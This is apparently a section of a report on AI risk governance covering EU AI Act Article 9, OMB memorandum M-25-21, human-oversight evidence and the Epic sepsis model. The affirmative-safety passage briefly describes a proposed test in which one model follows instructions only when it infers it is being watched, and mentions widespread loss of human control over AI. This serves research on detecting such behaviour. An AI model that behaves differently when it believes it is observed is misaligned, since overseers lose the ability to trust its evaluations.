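Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to determine whether its risks are acceptable, which the classification alone doesn't establish. The provider must do this through a documented process that continues for as long as the system is in use. For the sepsis alert, the provider is the company that sells it, and the hospital has separate duties as the deployer.

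1. The provider identifies and analyses known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. These would include missed cases, and also worse performance for older patients, since equal treatment is a fundamental right.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks of both intended use and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems. A busy doctor might use the sepsis score to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed. The developer never meant the score for that, but it could easily have predicted it.
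3. It evaluates further risks that emerge from data collected after release.
4. It adopts measures to deal with the risks. It has to remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual therefore can't stand in for a feasible design change.
5. It judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

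The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance to suit the intended purpose. It must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The HLEG Guidelines do not include the step of setting thresholds in advance.

The fifth step needs both judgements because small risks add up. If a system has ten independent hazards and each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, a provider might reasonably accept each one. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, which the provider might not accept. So splitting a large risk into smaller ones, a known way to make a risk matrix look better, shouldn't help a provider comply.

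Article 9 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The provider decides, and for most uses in Annex III it can also assess its own conformity with the law without an outside body. A market surveillance authority can challenge the decision later, but it has no figure to compare it with. Under the Act, a provider that has skipped a technically feasible improvement can't defend the residual risk by pointing out that the improvement was expensive. Otherwise, the provider has to choose its own limit, much as an organisation does under the AI RMF. The main difference is that the provider has to keep a record that an authority can demand to see.

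Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If one doctor has to answer alerts from four wards at night, some patients will wait too long, and the provider can do little except warn the hospital. The provider can probably do nothing about managers who discipline nurses for slow responses. Those risks are left to the hospital, its regulators and employment law, so a provider could correctly judge its product acceptable even if the service on the ward was unacceptable.

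### What the law took from the expert group

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the HLEG Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. Recital 27 of the final Act cites the HLEG's seven principles and describes them as non-binding, but most of them have a counterpart among the Act's binding duties.

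| Requirement in the HLEG Guidelines | Counterpart for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, data governance, alongside existing privacy law |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13, documentation, logs and information for deployers |
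| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, examination of data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Article 17, quality management, and Article 73, reporting of serious incidents |

Even the fall-back plan that the group included under safety reappears in Article 15, which lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. The environmental requirement fared worst, because it was harder to turn into a duty for a single product. The environmental impact of one CV-sorting program is small and hard to separate from that of the data centre it runs in.

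The classes of risk came from the group's later work. In June 2019 it published a second report, on policy. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, highlights recommendations including a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, the definition of red lines, a risk-based approach to new regulation, and a precautionary approach to especially risky AI. The group thus restored some of what it had dropped from the Guidelines two months earlier. The ban on social scoring became law, and the prohibited class can be read as a short list of red lines.

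The move from guidelines to law also narrowed the group's demands. The expert group wanted all seven requirements to apply to every AI system, adapted to its use. Under the Act, the detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the Commission says most AI systems pose little or no risk. A developer who follows the HLEG Guidelines when building a travel chatbot would think about fairness, robustness and accountability, whereas the rules for the Act's transparency class mainly require the developer to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

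### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. EU lawmakers postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026 intended to simplify the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) explains. The dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

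| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, and marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision |
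| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

A provider of recruitment software therefore has until December 2027 to set up the risk management process in Article 9, and the maker of the sepsis alert has until August 2028. Until those dates, both remain subject to other laws, such as those on discrimination, privacy and medical devices, but none of these requires the recruitment software provider to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

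One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. European standards bodies write *harmonised standards* at the Commission's request. Once such a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's researchers report that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, then a new one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

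The unfinished standards include prEN 18228, the draft on risk management meant to support Article 9 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Europe needed a new standard because existing international ones follow ISO 31000 in starting from an organisation's own objectives, whereas Article 9 concerns risks to the health, safety and rights of other people. The final text could make "acceptable" much more precise by specifying what evidence providers need, or when they should compare a system with human performance. It is unlikely to include figures, because one standard has to cover everything from exam scoring to border control. Until the standard is ready, each provider has to interpret Article 9 for itself.

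The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It published a draft on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the draft, which was open for consultation until 23 June, confirms that the rules it explains are postponed by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for products. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In early December the guidelines still appeared to be in draft.

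The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act, so even the final version won't settle disputed cases. National authorities will probably still consult the guidelines before challenging a provider's classification. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements, which should be more useful for Article 9.

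### Do fixed classes misjudge individual cases?

Classifying a system by its purpose is quick, but risk depends on much more than purpose. Dhiman summarises criticism that the Act's classes are static, come from a predetermined list, and take too little account of the likelihood and severity of harm in a given setting. A system can be high-risk under the Act even if an AI RMF assessment finds only modest residual risk, and the reverse is also possible.

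A small firm might use software to rank twelve applicants and then interview all twelve. The ranking can do little damage, but the software is still high-risk under the AI Act, so its provider must document its data and logs and follow Article 9. A companion chatbot that a lonely teenager talks to for hours each night could do much more harm. Unless it manipulates its user in a way that the Act prohibits, or counts as a medical device, the Act's risk classes may only require it to disclose that it is an AI system.

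Defenders of the list can argue that providers who assess their own systems have an incentive to understate the risk. Suppose that 100 systems are dangerous and a list correctly covers 80 of them. If providers assessed their own systems honestly, case by case, they might identify 90. But if the providers of a third of those 90 understate the risk to avoid the cost of compliance, only 60 dangerous systems come under the stricter rules. A less accurate rule can therefore protect more people if it is harder to evade. With a list, a company also knows whether the stricter rules apply before it spends money on development, and a court can apply the list without settling a dispute about probabilities.

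The list is less rigid than critics sometimes suggest. The exception for low-risk systems removes some harmless cases from Annex III. The Commission can add uses to the annex if their risk is at least as great as that of uses already on it, taking into account how severe and reversible the harm is and how much people depend on the outcome. Authorities can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. The class only determines whether Article 9 applies. The provider of a high-risk system still has to examine its actual risks, so the recruitment firm's modest risk should lead to modest measures.

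These replies work better for harmless systems inside the high-risk class than for dangerous ones outside it. A provider of an unlisted system has no duty under Article 9 to look for risks, so evidence for adding the system to the list has to come from elsewhere, probably after it has harmed people. Dhiman recommends that organisations record the legal class and the measured risk separately and never let a favourable measurement override a legal duty. It also seems sensible not to let a low legal class override a worrying measurement.

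### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

The expert group defines a trustworthy AI system as lawful, ethical and robust. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the Act instead treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU oversimplifies trust and oversells what its regulation can achieve.

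If a welfare office uses software to select benefit claims for investigation, the provider might test it, find that it wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants, and judge that risk acceptable. A claimant may still have good reasons not to trust the system. She had no part in that decision, and the office may take months to answer appeals or may have used an earlier program to cut benefits unfairly. Her trust depends on the office's motives and how it treats people after a mistake, as well as on the error rate.

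Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt worry that people's trust in AI systems may not match how trustworthy the systems are. People may avoid a reliable system because they distrust the institution behind it. They may also trust an unreliable one because it carries an official mark, which is the more dangerous mistake. High-risk systems will carry the CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets its legal requirements. For many systems, the marking will be based on the provider's own assessment, which few people are likely to know. Critics can reasonably cite the European Commission's statement that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer" as an example of overselling.

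A defender could answer that a law about risk doesn't need a theory of trust. Article 9 would oblige providers to reduce harm even if the word "trustworthy" appeared nowhere in the Act. The Act also imposes duties that go beyond limiting risk. Some deployers, including public bodies, have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and a person affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation. These duties could help the claimant, but they can't make the office answer her appeal any faster.

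The defence works for Article 9 but not for the Commission's publicity. An organisation may wrongly treat legal compliance as proof that the public ought to accept its system. A welfare office that wants claimants' trust would have to earn it in other ways, for example by publishing its error rates, letting claimants help decide which errors are tolerable, and correcting mistakes quickly.

### Should developers have to prove that risk is low enough?

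Under both the AI RMF and Article 9, the organisation that builds a system largely decides what level of risk is acceptable. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators decide this for the most capable AI. They would name the main categories of risk and set a maximum for each, and a developer would have to show that its activities keep the risk below that maximum. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper uses "high-risk AI" to mean highly capable systems that could harm whole societies, which is a very different category from the one in Annex III. The AI Act regulates most such systems through its separate rules for general-purpose models.

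This approach is modelled on safety regulation in other industries. In the United States, nuclear reactor designers must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. Manufacturers of baby cots must also provide positive evidence that their products are safe. Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative limits for AI: 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons or a widespread loss of human control over AI, 1 in 10,000 for a large increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society is unprepared for.

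Developers would support their case with several kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, including its responses to people who try to make it misbehave. Cognitive evidence comes from the model's internal workings. In one proposed test, researchers train one model to follow instructions and another to follow them only when it infers that someone is paying attention. They then choose inputs that produce identical outputs from both, and the developer must tell the models apart by examining their internals. Developmental evidence covers how the model was designed and trained, and would ideally include mathematical guarantees. Regulators would also look at the company's security against theft, its safety culture and its emergency plans.

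Wasil and colleagues praise the AI RMF for introducing a common vocabulary, and they strongly agree with NIST's stop rule. They object that the framework is voluntary and sets no risk tolerance. They would like a regulator to review the evidence and then apply the stop rule, which would remove the main weakness of leaving the rule to the company.

Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 independent trials, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Nobody can run such trials for a society losing control of its AI, so the developer would have to rely on indirect arguments. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that there were few formal guarantees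 for the most advanced systems. Their rule, applied strictly at that time, would probably have kept the most capable models off the market.

Supporters would accept that result. They argue that if a company can't show that its product is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the public shouldn't have to bear the uncertainty. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage on earlier flights, and Feynman argued that the survival of those flights didn't guarantee the safety of the next, because nobody fully understood the cause. Critics can reply that the rule also blocks benefits, such as new medicines, and that demanding impossible proof amounts to a ban that no parliament has voted for. The threshold might also encourage false precision, with companies building elaborate models to produce whatever figure the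 regulator requires.

The limits also need a unit. A 1-in-100,000 chance could apply to each model, each company or each year, and Wasil and colleagues don't specify which. If regulators approved 50 models a year, each with an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance over ten years would be about 1 in 200. Society might find that unacceptable even if every developer met the limit. The nuclear rule avoids part of this ambiguity by stating a frequency over time.

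These limits are also far below experts' estimates of the risk. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave most AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. A 10% chance is 10,000 times the strictest limit, although the survey covered the whole world and defined its risks differently. Critics of the limits can cite this gap as proof that they are unrealistic, while supporters can cite it as proof that developers are imposing far more risk than any nuclear power regulator would allow.

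Fixed thresholds are much easier to apply to ordinary high-risk systems, because their failures are common enough to count. A health authority could require a sepsis alert to catch at least 70% of cases in every age group. If the alert's true rate is about 80%, roughly 60 sepsis cases in each group would be enough to show that it meets the limit, allowing for the usual margin of error. Article 9 already requires the provider to define thresholds before testing, so the authority would only have to choose the number. The alert that caught 45% of cases among older patients would then fail, however much it had reduced the total.

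## Matching safeguards to the scale of the risk

If a health authority requires the sepsis alert to catch 70% of cases in every age group, the hospital still has to choose measures to meet that requirement. Under the HLEG Guidelines, the safety measures a system needs depend on how much risk it poses, which in turn depends on what the system can do. Where developers can foresee especially high risks, the expert group wants them to build and test safeguards in advance. Other things being equal, it also wants more extensive testing and stricter governance for systems that people are less able to oversee.

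NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* applies the same idea to an organisation's time and money. Risks of serious injury or death get the most urgent attention and the most thorough process, while uses that prove low-risk in their setting can wait. NIST suggests that systems whose outputs affect people, or that train on sensitive data, may get higher priority at first than systems that interact only with other machines, though the latter can still cause harm indirectly. For example, software that schedules repairs to a hospital's refrigerators has no contact with patients, but a scheduling error could spoil a batch of vaccines.

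The companion rule makes oversight and testing partly interchangeable. An organisation where a person checks every output can read the rule as permission to test less, which is reasonable only if that person catches the errors.

### Whether to use AI at all

"Proportionate" has another meaning in the UNESCO Recommendation. UNESCO wants an organisation to justify first its intention to use an AI system and then the particular method. Nothing in the system's life cycle should go beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim. The expert group and NIST mostly discuss how to protect people from a system that somebody already intends to use.

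In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor because a high school had tested face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The authority, applying privacy law, found that the school could have taken attendance in a less intrusive way, and this reasoning was much like UNESCO's later approach. Better encryption or a lower error rate would have reduced the risk but not changed that conclusion, because a teacher could have used a list of names.

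A system can also pass UNESCO's test and still need heavy safeguards. The sepsis alert has a legitimate aim, and the hospital's existing routine leaves 60 patients a year with late treatment. A strict reading of "necessary" would still rule out the alert, because the hospital could hire more nurses instead, while almost anything would pass if the word only meant "useful". A workable reading is that a system is necessary if no less intrusive method would achieve about the same result at a reasonable cost. NIST also touches on this question by making everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool".

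UNESCO says a human should make the final determination in grave or irreversible decisions, though it allows some flexibility. People may cede control to a system in limited contexts because it works better, but ceding control remains their decision, and responsibility stays with a person or a legal entity. "As a rule", AI systems should not be given life and death decisions. Some exceptions are hard to dispute, such as a system that has to close a gas valve when it detects a leak, without waiting for human approval.

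### Choosing among safeguards

The expert group describes three forms of human oversight. With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group notes is often neither possible nor desirable. This form suits decisions that are rare, serious and not urgent, provided the reviewer has information the system lacks. If a benefits office handles 5,000 claims a day, it needs about 52 full-time staff to spend five minutes reading each one. At 30 seconds a claim it needs only about five, but they wouldn't have time to read the claims, so their approval would be a formality.

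With a *human on the loop*, people help design the system, then monitor it in operation and step in when something looks wrong. This suits fast systems whose errors do little damage before someone notices. A *human in command* decides whether, when and how to use the system, taking its wider social and legal effects into account. Every system needs someone in this role, even if its outputs are trivial, and the role takes little effort.

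Other safeguards don't need a person watching, such as a *fallback plan* that takes over when the system fails. The expert group's examples are switching from a statistical method to fixed rules, and requesting a human operator before the system continues. If the sepsis software stops receiving data, nurses could calculate a simple warning score by hand. Fallbacks matter most where a service has to continue, and they work only if staff still practise them.

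With *abstention*, the system declines to answer when its confidence is low and refers the case to a person. How low depends on what a mistake costs. Let C be the cost of a wrong output, r the cost of a referral, and p the probability that the system is right. Letting the system answer costs (1 − p)C on average, so referral is cheaper whenever

p < 1 − r/C

This is a form of C. K. Chow's rule. If a referral costs $10 and a wrong drug dose costs $10,000, the system should refer every case where it is less than 99.9% sure. If the mistake is a misfiled invoice that costs $20 to fix, the system should refer only cases where it is less than 50% sure.

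The formula assumes that the person is always right. If reviewers make the wrong decision in 5% of referred cases, the threshold for the drug dose drops to 94.9%, because above that point the reviewer is the greater risk. The formula also assumes that the system is right 90% of the time when it is "90% sure". With unfamiliar inputs, the system's confidence can stop matching its accuracy, and it may then be confident but wrong in the cases it ought to refer.

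*Limits on scope* suit risks that fall on an identifiable group or come from one function. If the hospital uses the sepsis alert only for younger patients, for whom it works better, and keeps the old routine for older patients, 15 younger and 30 older patients a year get treatment late. That total of 45 is lower than the 48 who get treatment late with the alert on every ward, and neither group is worse off than under the old routine. The hospital would still have to check that treating patients differently by age is lawful.

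*Staged release* helps when nobody knows what will go wrong. Suppose the alert has an unknown fault that harms one patient in 200. Across the whole hospital, it would harm 50 people in a year. On a first ward with 500 admissions, it would harm two or three on average. The chance that it would harm at least one, and so give staff something to notice, is 92%. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of harming anyone on that ward, so a first stage without harm is weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen.

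*Shutdown* is the last resort. NIST lists the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function among its practical approaches to safety. Shutdown protects people only from the moment someone uses it. With 10,000 admissions a year, a fault that goes unnoticed for three weeks could affect about 575 patients before anyone shuts the system down.

The expert group illustrated proportionality with pairs of examples. Inaccurate shopping recommendations raise few ethical concerns compared with a system that assesses whether a prisoner should get parole, and a system that recommends songs is very different from one that proposes critical medical treatments. It didn't work these out safeguard by safeguard, but its rules and UNESCO's suggest something like this:

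| Safeguard | Shopping or music recommendations | Parole assessment | Medical treatment proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity check | Brief | Full, including whether a score adds anything to the case file | Full, compared with current care |
| Human approval | None | A board decides each case and gives its own reasons | A clinician decides, except in automatic emergencies |
| Supervision | Occasional review of totals and complaints | Regular comparison of outcomes between groups | Continuous review of errors and overrides |
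| Command | A product manager can withdraw it | The parole authority, answerable to the public | Hospital leadership |
| Fallback | A list of bestsellers | An ordinary hearing without a score | Standard clinical guidelines |
| Abstention | Rarely worth the cost | No score for people unlike those in the data | Referral whenever confidence is low |
| Limits on scope | No gambling adverts to children | No use for sentencing or policing | Only the conditions and ages tested |
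| Staged release | A small share of users | One region, alongside existing practice | One ward, with usual checks in place |
| Shutdown | Immediate | Immediate, with a review of past cases | Planned, so that care continues |

### The US rule for high-impact uses

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principle into minimum practices for US government agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025. The practices apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to jobs or public services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including both of the expert group's grave examples, parole (listed under law enforcement) and treatment (listed under healthcare).

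A federal hospital that wanted to use the sepsis alert would have to follow seven practices.

| Practice | What the agency does | For the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests against expected real-world outcomes, by querying the service if it can't see the model | Runs past patient records through the alert |
| Impact assessment | Records the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights. An uninvolved colleague reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk | The reviewer asks about older patients |
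| Ongoing monitoring | Looks for adverse effects and for changes in the system, its data or its setting | Compares catch rates every quarter |
| Training | Trains and assesses operators periodically on the specific system | Nurses learn what a missing score means |
| Human oversight | Provides oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Staff switch to a manual score |
| Appeals | Gives affected people a timely human review, when appropriate | A family asks for a review of a missed case |
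| Feedback | Lets users and the public comment, where appropriate | Nurses report false alarms |

If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must recertify the waiver every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, although agencies should apply the practices to them where practicable. The intelligence agencies are exempt altogether.

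The memorandum, M-25-21, was still in force in late August 2026. That month Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that the memorandum prevails wherever his own guidance conflicts with it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the minimum practices. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 445 high-impact uses in the inventory for 2025, or 12.3% of the total. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information on managing risk. Since the inventory covers the year before the deadline, some of that information may be missing because agencies had not yet finished the work.

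Whether a use of AI counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Kupor considers most uses in hiring, including screening CVs and even scoring candidates, typically not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a separate conclusion. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, or repeat its reasons without checking them against the application, the use counts as high-impact whatever the written procedure says. For CV screening, Kupor also wants agencies to check accuracy by sampling.

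Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that a tool can have a significant effect on an outcome and still fall outside the stricter category (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). This has already happened elsewhere. Brookings matched uses across two years of inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the stricter category, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of them, the stated reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

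Testing and monitoring are good ways to find out whether officials really review applications independently. But an agency that assumes they do can classify the tool as lower-impact and skip most of the practices that might show that the assumption is wrong.

### Do people catch the errors?

Experiments give reason to doubt the assumption. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. These were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and a federal hiring officer might be more careful. But the AI swayed the participants even though they had the CVs in front of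 them.

Expertise and training give only limited protection against bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had taken an AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with errors the researchers had planted in three cases. The doctors scored 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. Errors in half the cases would be unusually frequent for a real system, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm an ordinary error rate would do.

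*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different levels of experience. The 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
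| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

The way an organisation sets up the review also affects how well people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check AI suggestions. Some had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. This requirement made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting took less effort. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

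A reviewer can also do damage by overruling a system that was right. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and o the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

so review reduces errors only if o/c < e/(1 − e). Take a reviewer who catches half of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, review brings the error rate down to 4.4%. With a system that is wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises it to about 2.5%.

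This fits the broader evidence. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding test, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance which one that is. But as systems improve, a reviewer has to be increasingly selective to make the results more accurate.

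### False assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to spot and correct a system's errors. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, Green concluded that people mostly can't do this. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse, because human oversight makes a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output, though that official had no say over the design and often had no realistic chance of noticing the error.

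Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is appropriate for the decision at all and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then get to review the proposal before the agency could go ahead. This justification resembles UNESCO's necessity test, and UNESCO also calls for both individual reviewers and "inclusive public oversight".

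Better design can improve oversight. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested interfaces that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by asking for their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's suggestion did. Participants disliked the most effective designs, so a busy workplace might well drop them. Another method comes from airport security, where screening machines insert fake images of weapons among the luggage, which keeps staff alert and measures how many threats they catch. A benefits office could plant known errors among its claims in the same way.

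Defenders of human review can also point out that it does more than catch errors. A prisoner refused parole can question the board, offer new evidence and ask for reasons, and the board can show mercy. These have value even if the board is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for keeping a human decision-maker in parole cases, but not for relying on the board as a safety check.

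Green's criticism weakens the expert group's companion rule more than it weakens the case for human oversight. If a nominal reviewer counts as strong oversight, an organisation can cut its testing and end up with neither effective oversight nor adequate testing. The rule becomes much safer if organisations credit oversight only with the errors that reviewers caught in a trial with realistic time pressure. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors removes at most a fifth of the risk, and testing and other safeguards have to deal with the rest.

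Some officials are giving up on the human reviewer simply because they lack staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said his agency no longer had the people to do it. Rojas would let AI agents work unattended if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a strong risk framework, isolated networks and continuous monitoring. The companion rule recommends roughly the same approach. The danger is that staff cuts remove oversight immediately, while stricter governance has to wait for funding. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, where the giver is still responsible for the consequences.

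### Too much protection and too little

Safeguards on low-risk uses take time and money, and the delay can do harm. OPM's *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee* describes agencies as "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard while federal hiring took 87 days on average. An agency that requires a full impact assessment before anyone may use AI to draft a job advert leaves posts empty for longer and protects few people.

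Applying the same caution to every decision also takes attention away from the dangerous ones. Suppose an office's reviewers have 100 hours a day to check 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 could do serious harm. If they divide their time evenly, each decision gets 36 seconds. If they check only a sample of the other 9,000 and spend nearly all their time on the 1,000 dangerous ones, each of those gets almost six minutes.

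A large Swedish trial called MASAI shows that scaling effort to risk in this way can work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women having breast screening to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read only those with a score of 10, while one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, against 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. More reassuringly, the final results in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial did not test removing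 radiologists, and it took place in a programme with skilled readers and good follow-up.

The opposite mistake is to overlook small harms that affect many people. If a shopping recommender leads 20 million customers to waste $3 a year each, they lose $60 million in total, but no one loses enough to make a complaint worthwhile. The expert group compares a single shopping recommendation with a single parole decision, which can make the recommender look safer than it is.

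Harm can also add up when organisations share a tool. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is about 1 in 1,000. If they all rely on the same scoring tool and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in two. Each employer could still truthfully report that its own decision had a limited effect, since the applicant was free to apply elsewhere. This matters for US federal hiring because, as Kupor explains, OPM is adding AI features to the systems that agencies share. A quirk in how one tool reads CVs could hurt the same applicant's chances at several agencies.

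Classifying each use separately won't show how many people are affected in total or how many organisations depend on the same system, so somebody has to add these up. The US inventory could in principle allow this for federal agencies, but Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* notes that the entries usually describe a use in a single sentence. For low-risk uses, an organisation could, with little effort, record the number of people affected, check a small random sample of outputs, and set a number of users or complaints above which it has to assess the system again. A recommender with a thousand customers could then stay in the lightest class, while one with 20 million would get a proper review even if the software were identical.

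## Testing under realistic conditions before release

To match safeguards to a risk, an organisation needs to know how often its system fails. Before release, that figure usually comes from the developer's own tests, which may not reflect how the system performs in use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) calls for AI evaluations that focus on real-world use. It compares generative AI with bridges, medicines and food, which people can trust because they are rigorously assessed.

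### Epic's sepsis model

The invented sepsis alert in the earlier examples has a real counterpart, the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software to hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

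In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of the model on 38,455 of the university's own hospitalisations. The AUC was only 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With alerts at a score of 6 or above, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, nearly one in five, but caught only 843 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. About 12% of the flags were correct. Only 183 of the flags were for patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flags to find one patient whose treatment the alert could have brought forward.

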